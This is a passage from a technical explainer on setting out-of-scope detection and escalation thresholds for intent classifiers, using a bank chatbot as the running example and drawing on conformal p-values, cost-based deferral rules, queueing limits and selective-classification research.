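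An operator with only 200 held-out queries can choose a more cautious threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes how to keep the false-flag rate at or below the target with a chosen probability. For a 5% target and 90% probability, the threshold rises from the tenth-highest of the 200 scores to the sixth-highest. It then flags 3.0% of in-scope queries on average but misses more out-of-scope ones. With 2,000 held-out queries, the average would be 4.4%, which is closer to the target.

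### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses a query's score as a rank among the held-out scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it in a way that amounts to

p = (1 + number of held-out queries that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 3 of 200 held-out queries score at least as high as a new query, the new query's p-value is 4/201, or about 2%. An operator with a 5% target flags every query with a p-value of 5% or less. With 200 held-out queries, this means flagging every query that scores above the tenth-highest held-out score.

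The guarantee follows from a counting argument and holds for any score, even a poor one. If the new query is in scope and comes from the same source as the 200 held-out queries, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/201, just under 5%.

The argument holds only if the 201 queries are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random draws from the same stream of customer messages are exchangeable. Queries that crowd workers wrote before launch are probably not exchangeable with what customers type afterwards.

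Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a threshold set on held-out data can flag far more in-scope queries than intended when the wording changes. They treated 38 of the Banking77 intents as in scope and set thresholds to flag 5% of in-scope queries. They then had a language model rewrite 500 in-scope queries without changing the intent. Mahalanobis distance flagged all of the rewritten queries, and nearest neighbours flagged 73%. In a control test on film-review sentences from the same source as the held-out ones, both methods flagged 5%, as intended. The scores came from a language model without fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned classifier might react less to wording.

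The guarantee does not limit how many out-of-scope queries the detector misses, because the calculation uses no out-of-scope examples. In the same Banking77 test, Mahalanobis distance flagged only 18% of queries from the 39 withheld intents, and nearest neighbours flagged 9%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the held-out sets an operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues point out that this may not satisfy a company that has only one such set and will use it for many decisions. The ranges in the table above are more informative for that company.

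P-values can also be used to limit the share of flagged queries that are in scope, which a fixed 5% threshold does not do. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m queries from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m, and flags the first k queries. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values, the expected share of in-scope queries among those k is at most q, again on average over held-out sets. But the procedure needs a batch of queries, so it would suit an overnight review of the bank's logs better than live routing, where a chatbot has to respond to each query as it arrives. It also needs plenty of held-out data. With 200 held-out queries, no p-value can be lower than 1/201, so for a batch of 1,000 queries and q = 10%, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 50 queries.

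### Tuning on both kinds of query

If the operator also has some out-of-scope queries, they can include them in a validation set, which is a set of labelled queries used to choose settings, and measure how many each threshold misses. One rule, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to choose the threshold that maximises the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

Suppose a lenient threshold gives the bank 93% in-scope accuracy and 60% out-of-scope recall, and a strict one gives 85% and 75%. This rule picks the strict threshold because its accuracy and recall add up to 160, compared with 153 for the lenient one. Among 900 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries, the strict threshold catches 15 more out-of-scope queries but mishandles 72 more in-scope ones. The rule weights a point of recall the same as a point of accuracy, regardless of how harmful each kind of error is or how common out-of-scope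 queries are. The rule that Larson and colleagues used favors in-scope accuracy, because in-scope queries dominated their validation set.

The chosen threshold also depends heavily on which out-of-scope queries are in the validation set. On Banking77, Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for near and far out-of-scope queries, and catching the near ones required a much stricter threshold. As a result, in-scope accuracy was much lower in the near test than in the far one, although the in-scope test queries were the same. An operator who tunes on far queries will get the more lenient threshold and will probably not notice how many near queries it lets through.

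DROID, the system with two sentence encoders, illustrates the problem. Rashwan and colleagues state that they chose its threshold of 0.7 using only in-scope data, by maximising accuracy on known intents. That can't work as described, because flagging an in-scope query always counts as an error, so a threshold of zero would do at least as well as any other. Their account of the experiments shows that the validation set also contained 221 reading-comprehension questions like those in DROID's training data. These questions are nothing like what a bank's customers send, and DROID could presumably separate them easily at many thresholds. The value of 0.7 is therefore a poor guide to where the threshold should be for a request such as opening a joint account.

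Li, Wang and colleagues compared tuned thresholds with conformal ones for a linear detector they had trained on out-of-scope examples. On four of five datasets, the tuned thresholds flagged no in-scope queries and caught 93% to 95% of the out-of-scope ones. The conformal thresholds caught all of the out-of-scope queries on those datasets but flagged 1.1% to 8.6% of the in-scope ones. On the fifth, Banking77, the two thresholds gave almost the same results. Li, Wang and colleagues prefer the conformal thresholds because only those come with a limit on false flags. But a tuned threshold that flags no in-scope queries may well be the better choice for a bank that can tolerate missing a few out-of-scope ones.

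An operator who has no realistic out-of-scope queries could use generated ones instead, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) proposes. A bank could also write requests for services it offers in branches but not through the assistant. Real messages from the logs, labelled by someone who knows all the intents, would be better than either.

### Why the threshold needs data of its own

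Developers often use one validation set both to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, tested how this affects four scores on seven intent datasets, using RoBERTa and averaging over ten random seeds. In one set-up, they used all the in-scope validation queries for both purposes. In the other, they reserved a random third of those queries for choosing the threshold and used the rest for tuning. In both, they also used out-of-scope validation queries and chose the threshold with the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

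The table gives the F1 on test queries, in percent, averaged over all labels, including out-of-scope. In each cell, the first number is for the shared validation set and the second is for the held-out third.

| Dataset | Top probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 93.0 → 93.6 | 93.2 → 94.0 | 87.9 → 94.2 | 53.8 → 94.1 |
| ROSTD | 91.1 → 90.5 | 91.9 → 91.3 | 86.7 → 95.7 | 59.2 → 95.6 |
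| Banking77, 50 intents known | 78.3 → 77.8 | 79.5 → 79.5 | 57.8 → 80.1 | 7.3 → 80.0 |
| CLINC150 banking | 83.3 → 83.5 | 83.4 → 82.0 | 20.7 → 84.2 | 31.5 → 84.2 |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 81.2 → 82.7 | 80.5 → 81.5 | 61.1 → 88.8 | 44.3 → 88.4 |
| Banking77, 75% of intents known | 87.8 → 87.5 | 87.9 → 87.2 | 37.8 → 87.9 | 23.7 → 88.4 |
| StackOverflow, 75% of labels known | 86.7 → 86.8 | 87.1 → 87.2 | 74.7 → 87.8 | 28.2 → 87.9 |

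The distance scores did worse than top probability on every dataset with a shared validation set, but better on every dataset with held-out data. The problem did not show in AUROC, which was 97.4% for cosine similarity on CLINC150 in both set-ups.

The worst case was cosine similarity on Banking77 with 50 known intents, where the threshold was so strict that the system flagged nearly every test query. Its accuracy was 52.5%, while flagging every query would have given 51%.

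Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted to the validation queries, which made the representations of those queries look more typical than those of new ones. Their plots for CLINC150 support the idea that the validation queries were unrepresentative. Many in-scope test queries had Mahalanobis distances above 3,000, but no in-scope validation query seemed to. The distances of the held-out third almost exactly matched those of the test queries.

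However, the definition of the cosine score suggests a more direct cause. The score is a query's highest similarity to any query in the validation set. When the threshold is set on that same set, each in-scope validation query may match itself, with a similarity of exactly 1. The threshold would then be close to 1, and nearly every new query would fail it. The paper does not discuss this possibility, but it would explain why cosine similarity had an AUROC of 100.0% on all seven shared validation sets and why top probability barely changed. If overfitting were the whole cause, top probability should also look better on the shared validation queries, but on CLINC150 its AUROC was 96.2% on those and 96.4% on the held-out third.

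Mahalanobis distance could have a milder form of the same problem. If the averages and covariance were computed from the validation queries, those queries would look typical by construction, especially if there were few of them. Khosla and Gangadharaiah do not say which queries they used, but the results are consistent with this explanation. With a shared validation set, the F1 of Mahalanobis distance was 20.7% and 61.1% on the two datasets with 500 in-scope validation queries, and 87% to 88% on the two with 3,000 or more.

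Under either explanation, the operator needs to set the threshold on queries that haven't been used for anything else, including as reference points for a distance score. Setting aside a third of the validation queries did little harm in these tests, since top probability and energy never lost more than 1.4 points.

### Learning a boundary for each label

Adaptive decision boundaries remove the need to choose a threshold by hand. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, start from a trained BERT classifier, compute the average representation of each label's training queries, and learn a radius around each average. A new query is classified as out-of-scope if it lies outside every label's radius. Otherwise it gets the label with the nearest average. The method needs no out-of-scope examples.

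To learn the radius Δ of a label, they minimise

(1/N) Σ |d_i − Δ|

where d_i is the distance from training query i to the label's average. A query outside the radius pushes it outwards, and a query inside pulls it inwards. They describe the result as a balance between rejecting known intents and accepting unknown ones. The two pushes are equally strong, however, so the formula reaches its minimum at the median distance, where half of the training queries lie outside the radius. In practice the boundaries must be looser than that for new queries. With three quarters of the CLINC150 intents known, F1 on the known intents was 88.6%, which would be hard to reach while flagging half of the in-scope queries.

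Adaptive boundaries did far better than top probability in the original tests, which used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for top probability. On StackOverflow with 75% of labels known, F1 over all labels was 86.0% for adaptive boundaries and 78.0% for top probability. When Khosla and Gangadharaiah tuned the threshold on held-out data and used RoBERTa for both methods, the scores were 87.6% and 86.8%. Much of the original lead therefore seems to come from a badly placed threshold.

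They also compared adaptive boundaries with Mahalanobis distance, whose threshold they set on the held-out third. Mahalanobis distance was significantly better on four of the seven datasets, with the largest lead on CLINC150's credit-card queries (88.8%, against 82.8% for adaptive boundaries with BERT and 79.4% with RoBERTa). On the other three datasets, adaptive boundaries with RoBERTa scored 0.1 to 1.0 points higher. Mahalanobis distance had an advantage in this comparison because its threshold was set using out-of-scope validation queries, while the boundaries were set without them. An operator without such queries therefore has more reason to consider adaptive boundaries than these results suggest.

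### One threshold or one per label

A single threshold can flag in-scope queries at very different rates for different labels. Suppose the bank's four intents are equally common and the threshold flags 5% of in-scope queries overall. It might flag 1% of requests to check a balance, which customers phrase in similar ways, but 12% of reports of a lost card, in which customers often explain what happened. Customers reporting a lost card would then reach the fallback most often, although their requests are the most urgent.

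An early method with one threshold per label was *DOC* (2017). It replaces softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, and sets the threshold for label i at

t_i = max(0.5, 1 − ασ_i)

where σ_i measures how far the label's training queries fall short of a probability of 1, and α is a constant. If α is 2 and σ_i is 0.1, a query needs a probability of 0.8 to get that label. A label with more varied queries gets a lower bar. But the spread comes from training queries, on which a classifier is usually more confident than on new ones, so the thresholds are likely to be too strict.

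*Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), a study of images, proposes setting each label's threshold at the same quantile of that label's own scores. The operator still chooses only one number, such as 5%. For a text classifier, it makes sense to group the held-out queries by predicted label, since the true label of a new query is unknown.

The drawback is that each threshold rests on far fewer queries. CLINC150 has 20 validation queries per intent. With a 5% target, the threshold for an intent is then the highest of its 20 scores, and the true false-flag rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. With fewer than 19 queries, no conformal p-value can be as low as 5%, so the rule never flags anything. Rounding can also push the average false-flag rate below the target. With 30 queries, the threshold is still the highest score, but the average rate is 3.2%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal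 Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this gap is always smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of queries. That bound is negligible for 2,000 queries but not for 30.

A new assistant may have only five examples per intent. Holding out one example for each of Banking77's 77 intents would remove a fifth of the training data and yield 77 queries, enough to set a rough global threshold but not separate ones. Reusing another classifier's threshold is risky. *Task-Adaptive Negative Envision for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2020) simulated 45,000 image tasks with few examples per label and found that the best threshold varied widely between 0 and 1. A reasonable compromise is to start with one global threshold and give an intent its own only once it has a few hundred held-out queries.

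### Default thresholds in commercial platforms

Many operators never set a threshold, because their chatbot platform comes with one. These platforms flag a query when its confidence score is too low. The defaults for Dialogflow CX (Google Cloud's *NluSettings*), Cognigy, NICE CXone (*Fallback and Safety Nets*) and Uniphore come from the companies' own documentation. The figure for Amazon Lex comes from a user's post on the AWS forum, *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, and the entry for Microsoft's conversational language understanding service (CLU) comes from a third-party guide, *Intent Confidence Score Threshold*.

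| Platform | Default threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX | 0.3 | "no-match" event |
| Amazon Lex | 0.4 | fallback intent added to the results |
| Cognigy | 0.4 | asks for confirmation down to 0.2 |
| NICE CXone | 0.4 | fallback |
| Uniphore | 0.7 | no intent returned |
| Microsoft CLU | none | top intent always wins |

Developers using Rasa have chosen very different thresholds for its FallbackClassifier. One asked in *FallbackClassifier threshold advice* whether 0.7 was too strict, since some intents scored around 0.6, and was told that it depended on the data. Another, in *Fallback issues and policy advice*, had set the threshold to 0.05.

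These numbers are not comparable because they apply to scores that are not comparable. AWS describes the Lex score in *nluIntentConfidence* as relative, not absolute, and says it may change as the service improves, so a threshold that works today may need resetting. The threshold is also not always the only rule that sends a message to the fallback. The user on the AWS forum reported that a long message about removing a late husband's name from a policy went to the fallback although its intent had scored 0.78.

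Even when two platforms both use softmax, a fixed threshold depends on the number of intents. Uniphore's scores always add up to 100%, as softmax probabilities do. With such scores, an assistant with two intents always gives one of them at least 50%, so a threshold of 0.4 would never flag anything. If the top logit leads each of the others by g, its probability among K intents is

p = 1 / [1 + (K − 1) exp(−g)]

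The top intent needs a logit lead of 1.9 to reach 0.7 with four intents, and 5.9 with 150. A bank that keeps the default threshold while adding intents therefore makes it stricter, unless the classifier's logits spread out to match.

Zhang, Xu and Lin's results for top probability with a fixed threshold of 0.5 fit this pattern. With a quarter of the labels known, the method's out-of-scope F1 was 13% on StackOverflow (5 labels), 41% on Banking77 (19 labels) and 51% on CLINC150 (38 labels), though the datasets also differ in other ways. The method also did worse in their experiments with more labelled training data. More training made the classifier more confident about everything, including unknown intents, so fewer queries fell below 0.5.

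Rasa's older documentation page *Confidence and Fallback Intents* recommends choosing the cutoff by comparing the confidence of correct and incorrect predictions on a test set. The quantile method also works on these platforms. The operator sends several hundred held-out in-scope queries through the assistant, records the confidence of each top intent, and sets the cutoff to the value that 95% of these scores exceed. In Dialogflow CX, the operator can do this separately for each conversation flow and language.

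## Choosing how many queries to escalate

The number of queries the fallback will receive, and how many of them belong there, depend on the threshold and on prevalence (the share of incoming queries that are out-of-scope), as well as on the detector's AUROC. Suppose the bank's assistant receives 10,000 queries a day, and its threshold flags 5% of in-scope queries and 80% of out-of-scope ones.

| Prevalence | Out-of-scope, flagged | In-scope, flagged | Total flagged | Out-of-scope precision |
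|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 575 | 14% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 475 of 9,500 | 875 | 46% |
| 68% | 5,440 of 6,800 | 160 of 3,200 | 5,600 | 97% |

The detector and its AUROC are the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, about six of every seven flagged queries are requests the assistant supports. To raise precision to 50% at that prevalence without losing recall, the bank would have to cut the share of in-scope queries it flags from 5% to 0.8%.

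An out-of-scope prevalence of 68% would be strange for a bank, but it is common in research. In Zhang and colleagues' test of far banking queries, two thirds of the queries were out of scope. Precision measured on such a test will be much higher than in use.

An operator can estimate prevalence from unlabelled traffic. If the threshold flags a share f of in-scope queries and a share R of out-of-scope ones, and the escalation rate is e, then

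prevalence = (e − f) / (R − f)

With an escalation rate of 8.75%, this gives an estimated prevalence of 5%. The estimate depends on accurate values for recall and the false-positive rate. If recall on real traffic is 60% instead of 80%, the same escalation rate implies a prevalence of 6.8%.

### Chow's rule

The right threshold depends on what errors and handovers cost. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the analysis to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose acting on a wrong label costs the bank 20 and a handover to staff costs 4. If the label has a probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs 20p on average. Escalating is cheaper when

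20p > 4, or p > 0.2

In general, the bank should escalate when p exceeds the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error.

If every query were in scope and the classifier were calibrated, p would be 1 minus the top probability, and the bank would escalate queries with a top probability below 80%. Out-of-scope queries add another way to be wrong:

p = P(out-of-scope) + P(in-scope) × (1 − top probability)

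A query with a top probability of 90% and a 15% chance of being out of scope has p = 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235. The bank should escalate it, although neither risk alone reaches 0.2.

With these costs, the detector in the table saves money at 5% prevalence but may not at 1%. At 5%, the 875 handovers cost 3,500 and prevent 400 out-of-scope errors worth 8,000. At 1%, the 575 handovers cost 2,300 and prevent out-of-scope errors worth 1,600. The bank then loses money unless the classifier would have mislabelled at least 35 of the 495 flagged in-scope queries.

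These totals don't show whether the bank is flagging too many queries. Even at 5% prevalence, the queries just above the threshold may have a p well below 0.2, and the bank would then save more by flagging fewer. To check, it could label a sample of real traffic, group the queries by score and measure how often the classifier's label is wrong in each group. The result holds only while prevalence stays close to that of the sample.

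### Fallbacks that err and labels with unequal costs

A fallback makes mistakes too. If it mishandles a share r of the queries it receives, and each mistake also costs 20, escalating a query costs 4 + 20r on average, so the bank should escalate when p > 0.2 + r. With a fallback that is wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The value of r should be the fallback's error rate on similar queries, which may be much higher than its average if it tends to get the same queries wrong as the classifier.

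Mao treats the choice between accepting and abstaining as a special case of choosing among several experts, each with its own price and error rate. Suppose an error costs the bank 20, and it can send a query to a larger model, which costs 0.5 and errs 15% of the time, or to a person, who costs 4 and errs 5% of the time. The expected costs are 3.5 and 5, so the larger model is the better choice when p is above 0.175. The person is worth the extra cost only for queries on which the larger model errs more than 22.5% of the time.

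The cost of an error also depends on the label. Suppose the assistant could also give opening hours, and that a wrong money transfer costs 100 and a wrong opening hour costs 2. For transfers, the cut-off is 4/100, so the bank should escalate unless the label is at least 96% likely to be correct. For opening hours, the bank should never escalate, because a handover costs more than the mistake.

The cost of an error can depend on the true label as well as the predicted one. Suppose a customer writes "my purse got stolen, is my money still there", and the classifier gives "check balance" 90% and "report lost card" 10%. If overlooking a lost card costs 200, answering with the balance has an expected cost of 20. If blocking a card unnecessarily costs 5, treating the message as a lost card has an expected cost of 4.5. A handover costs 4, so it is the cheapest option even though the classifier is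 90% confident.

All these rules need reliable probabilities. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that a threshold on confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one, and that they proposed training a separate model to decide when to abstain. Mao develops a two-stage version, in which the classifier comes first and the second model learns when to defer. This would leave a deployed classifier unchanged, but it needs labelled examples of the classifier's mistakes.

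### A fixed number of staff

Many operators have a set number of people on shift, so they can't buy one more handover at a fixed price. If the bank's staff can take 300 handovers a day out of 10,000 queries, the bank can meet this quota by ranking queries by the expected saving from escalating them and escalating the top 3%. To route queries as they arrive, it can set the threshold at the score that 3% of recent queries exceeded. Setting this threshold requires no labels, unlike setting one for a chosen false-flag rate. If all errors cost the same, the score only has to rank queries correctly.

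*Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues, 2024) shows that a cap on escalation leads to the same kind of rule as fixed prices. The cap acts as a higher price for a handover. If the 300th query in the ranking has a p of 0.5, accepting the next one costs about 10, so an extra handover at 4 would save about 6 and the bank should consider hiring. If the 300th query has a p of 0.1, staff should stop before they reach the quota.

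A quota keeps the workload steady, but the number of errors varies. If the share of out-of-scope queries rose from 5% to 10%, there would be 1,000 of them a day, and at least 700 would get through.

The quota also has to stay below full capacity, because flagged queries do not arrive evenly. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention...*, model the review desk as a queue with random arrivals and random handling times. The queue grows without limit unless

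λr / (kμ) < 1

where λ is the number of queries per hour, r the escalation rate, k the number of staff and μ the number of cases each can handle per hour. Suppose the 10,000 queries arrive over ten hours, the bank escalates 8.75% of them, and a handover takes six minutes on average. Nine people are just enough by this formula, but the same queueing model gives an average wait of about 22 minutes. With ten people the wait falls to about three minutes, and with eleven to one.

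### Why the best novelty detector may not be the best router

Out-of-scope precision counts every flagged in-scope query as a false alarm, even when the classifier would have mislabelled the query and flagging it prevents an error. Suppose the bank's classifier mislabels 10% of in-scope queries, and the bank compares two scores at 5% prevalence.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries flagged | 400 | 425 |
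| In-scope queries flagged | 475 | 475 |
| In-scope queries flagged that had a wrong label | 300 | 50 |
| Errors prevented | 700 | 475 |
| Errors among accepted queries | 750 of 9,125 (8.2%) | 975 of 9,100 (10.7%) |

Score B is the better novelty detector because it catches more out-of-scope queries than Score A while flagging the same number of in-scope ones, but Score A is better for routing queries.

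Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Its two basic quantities are coverage, the share of queries accepted, and selective risk, the average loss on accepted queries. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) extended selective classification to a mix of in-distribution and out-of-distribution queries. They assigned a loss of β to each accepted in-distribution query that gets the wrong label and 1 − β to each accepted out-of-distribution query.

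The table gives results for a network trained to recognise 200 kinds of object and tested on nine sets of unfamiliar images. It shows the percentage of each kind of image accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images that the network labels correctly. Lower is better in both columns.

| Score | Familiar but mislabelled | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 52.1 | 43.3 |
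| Entropy | 54.1 | 38.2 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 |
| Virtual-logit matching | 78.1 | 38.1 |

The energy score caught more of the unfamiliar images than top probability did, but far fewer of the classifier's mistakes. On photographs of plants and animals, its lead in ordinary novelty detection came mainly from giving higher familiarity scores to familiar images that the classifier had mislabelled. This raises the AUROC for novelty detection but makes routing worse.

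Whether mislabelled or out-of-scope queries matter more depends on how common out-of-scope queries are. If the bank's classifier were right about 96% of in-scope queries, as BERT was on CLINC150, it would mislabel 380 queries a day at 5% prevalence and face 500 out-of-scope ones. At 1% prevalence, it would mislabel 396 and face 100 out-of-scope ones, so the bank would gain more from catching the mislabelled queries. Xia and Bouganis found the same pattern with images. Top probability had the lowest risk when most of the errors were mislabelled images, and other scores improved relative to it as the share of unfamiliar images grew. Energy and virtual-logit matching overtook it only when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, and always did worse when they were similar.

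### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. The operator sorts labelled queries from most to least familiar, accepts them one at a time, and plots the error rate among the accepted queries against the share accepted. A lower curve means fewer errors for the same number of handovers. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage. Unlike AUROC, the curve changes with prevalence, so the bank has to draw it from a realistic mix of queries.

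Papers define coverage differently. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of in-distribution inputs that are accepted, even when the test also contains out-of-distribution inputs. An operator who wants to read the number of escalated queries off the curve needs the share of all queries that are accepted.

There is less evidence on text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* compared selective risk on four pairs of closely related text collections. A Llama-2 7B classifier with an extra label, trained on generated out-of-distribution examples, had lower risk than the usual scores. Because that classifier was newly trained, the result does not show which post-hoc score works best for routing.

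### Combining two scores

Xia and Bouganis designed a combined score, SIRC, to catch novelty without giving up top probability's ability to catch mistakes. It multiplies the doubt about the label by a factor that stays close to 1 unless the representation is very unusual. Written as an unfamiliarity score, with top probability and the residual from virtual-logit matching, it is

U = (1 − max p) × [1 + exp((r − μ)/σ − 3)]

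Here r is the length of the residual, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r on in-scope data. The factor is 1.05 for a residual of average length, 2 at three standard deviations above average, and 56 at seven.

In the earlier three-intent example, the top-probability score was 0.009 for both the jazz request and the electricity bill, and 0.48 for the credit-card request. If the jazz request had a residual seven standard deviations above average and the other two had average residuals, the combined scores would be 0.51 for the jazz request, 0.01 for the electricity bill and 0.50 for the credit-card request. A threshold of 0.2 would then flag the jazz request and the ambiguous credit-card request and accept the electricity bill. This 0.2 doesn't have the same meaning as the 0.2 in Chow's rule, because the combined score is no longer a probability.

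In the image tests, this version accepted 52.1% of the mislabelled images and 35.0% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 52.1% and 43.3% for top probability alone. A version with entropy in place of top probability accepted 54.0% and 30.1%. On frames from colonoscopy videos, where the residual was useless, adding it to entropy raised the share accepted only from 17.6% to 18.1%, while virtual-logit matching accepted 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. Xia and Bouganis later extended the method to several secondary scores at once, which made the improvement more consistent.

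Narasimhan and colleagues criticise the multiplication. They derived the optimal rule, which adds the two kinds of risk. With the bank's costs, it becomes

20 × (1 − top probability) + 16 × (odds that the query is out-of-scope) > 4

The 16 is what the bank saves by escalating an out-of-scope query, 20 minus the handover cost of 4. Once the odds exceed 0.25, the bank should escalate no matter how confident the classifier is. SIRC might not escalate, because it multiplies by one minus the top probability, which is almost zero when the top probability is 99.9999%. The residual would have to be about 15 standard deviations above average to raise such a query's score above 0.2.

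Calculating the odds for the optimal rule requires knowing what out-of-scope queries look like, so Narasimhan and colleagues substitute an existing novelty score for the density ratio used to calculate those odds. In tests by Li, Sha and colleagues, the additive and multiplicative rules performed almost identically. On one image classifier, tested with unfamiliar images that were very different from the familiar ones, both had an average risk of about 35.5%, compared with 36.8% for top probability. On a larger classifier, their risk was slightly higher than top probability's, at 10.3% compared with 9.8%.

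Li, Sha and colleagues propose keeping the scores separate, with one threshold for novelty and another for likely mistakes, and accepting an input only if it passes both. They paired top probability with various other scores and measured an F1 score that counts only accepted, correctly labelled inputs as successes. The best pairing raised F1 from 67.4% to 67.7% when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones, and from 57.0% to 59.2% when they were very different.

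Even these small gains are optimistic because the thresholds were chosen to fit the test data. Two thresholds chosen this way can never do worse than one, since one of them can be set to let everything through. In a fairer test, the thresholds came from validation data with photographs as the unfamiliar images, and the test used handwritten digits instead. F1 was 24.4% with top probability alone and 26.0% with both scores. The best pair of thresholds for the digits would have reached 31.9%, so the choice of validation data mattered more than the second score.

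### Two thresholds on one score

Two thresholds can also divide queries into three groups. Suppose the bank has a calibrated probability p that a query is out-of-scope. It can accept the label, hand the query to staff, or reply automatically that it can't help. If we ignore mistakes on in-scope queries, accepting has an expected cost of 20p. A handover costs 4. If turning away a customer whose request was supported costs 10, the automatic reply has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The bank should accept the label when p is below 0.2, reply automatically when p is above 0.6, and hand the rest to staff.

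*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) covers this arrangement for yes-or-no decisions with a limited review budget. When both kinds of error matter equally, reviewing a case whose probability of being a "yes" is p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average, so reviewers should take the cases closest to 0.5. When the aim is to maximise F1, the best range of probabilities to review is usually lower and need not be symmetrical.

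One simulation used sets of 10,000 cases, with probabilities clustered near 0 and near 1, and tested 900 pairs of thresholds 100 times each. With 20% of cases under review, the best pair had an F1 of about 0.93, and further review brought diminishing returns. The clusters were not very extreme (the upper one had an average probability of 88%), so many automatic decisions were still wrong.

Muric and Minton tested the procedure on scores from their own system for matching duplicate records and got an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs under review. They had no correct labels for these pairs, so they calculated F1 by assuming that the system's probabilities were accurate and that reviewers never made mistakes. An overconfident system would get an equally high F1, so the result shows that the procedure runs on real scores but is little evidence of how well it works.

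### Conformal deferral with unequal costs

Singh and colleagues use conformal prediction sets to decide what to escalate. The set includes each label whose probability is high enough compared with held-out examples of that label. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on it, and if it contains both labels or neither, a person decides. For an intent classifier, an empty set would suggest that the query is novel, and a set of two labels would suggest that it is ambiguous, so the two cases could go to different fallbacks.

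In 3,150 experiments on 15 tabular datasets, such as credit defaults and truck failures, one of the two classes was always rarer. The experiments covered seven types of model, three calibration settings and ten random seeds. The prediction sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. With a single threshold for both classes, they contained it for only 30.5% of rare cases, because the common class determined the threshold. Using a separate threshold for each class raised this to 92.2%.

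The evidence on costs is weaker. Singh and colleagues assign a cost of 10 to missing a rare case, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a review. They report an average cost of 0.313 per case with review, 39% less than the 0.510 for a cost-tuned threshold without review. However, their summary table lists 0.340 for the same cost-tuned threshold, which would reduce the saving to 8%.

They also derive the highest price at which review pays for itself:

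break-even price = (cost of errors without review − cost of errors with review) / share reviewed

In Singh and colleagues' summary table, separate thresholds reduced the cost from 0.340 to 0.143 with 38.3% of cases sent to review. The cost-controlled version reduced it to 0.021 but sent 71.9% to review. If these costs exclude reviews, the break-even cost per review is 0.51 with separate thresholds and only 0.44 with the cost-controlled version. At 0.5 per review, separate thresholds would barely lower the total cost. Elsewhere in the paper, the break-even cost is higher, rising from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case rises from 5 to 50. Singh and colleagues also found that the savings lasted only while reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

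The formula is more useful to an operator than those averages. If the bank counts only out-of-scope errors, its break-even price for a handover is 8,000/875 = 9.1 at 5% prevalence and 1,600/575 = 2.8 at 1%.

### When escalating more queries lowers accuracy

Escalating the queries with the lowest confidence should make the classifier more accurate on the rest, but it can make it less accurate. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 90% of the 1,000 queries with the highest confidence and 96% of the next 500. Its accuracy is 92% if all 1,500 are accepted, but falls to 90% if those 500 are escalated.

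Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, calls such a band an inversion zone and proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold gets stricter if and only if there are no inversion zones. This is because accuracy at the looser threshold is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy above it, so removing the band lowers accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than the queries above it.

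Doku tested the idea on ranking and triage systems, not on text classifiers. Confidence worked well for assigning 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways. Accuracy rose from 34.8% on all cases to 64.3% on the most confident 23% and 98.6% on the most confident 0.9%. Confidence also worked for predicting new users' film ratings, where it depended on how many ratings each film had. The typical error fell from 1.057 to 1.012 as the system withheld up to a quarter of its predictions.

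When the task was to predict later ratings from earlier ones, withholding 10% of predictions lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. Counts of past ratings measure how much data the system has but don't show whose tastes have changed. Adjusting the thresholds on recent data did not help, because the ranking was wrong. Disagreement among five separately trained models was a better signal, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Doku concludes that abstaining helps when uncertainty comes from missing data and is unreliable when it comes from changed circumstances, though the evidence for failure comes mainly from this one dataset.

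An energy score could create an inversion zone in the bank's assistant even if customers' behaviour doesn't change. Ambiguous requests score as familiar, so the queries with the safest scores may include many that the classifier gets wrong. The bank can check this by grouping labelled queries by score and comparing the error rates of neighbouring groups. Where a supposedly safer group has a higher error rate, Doku recommends improving the confidence score or merging the groups.

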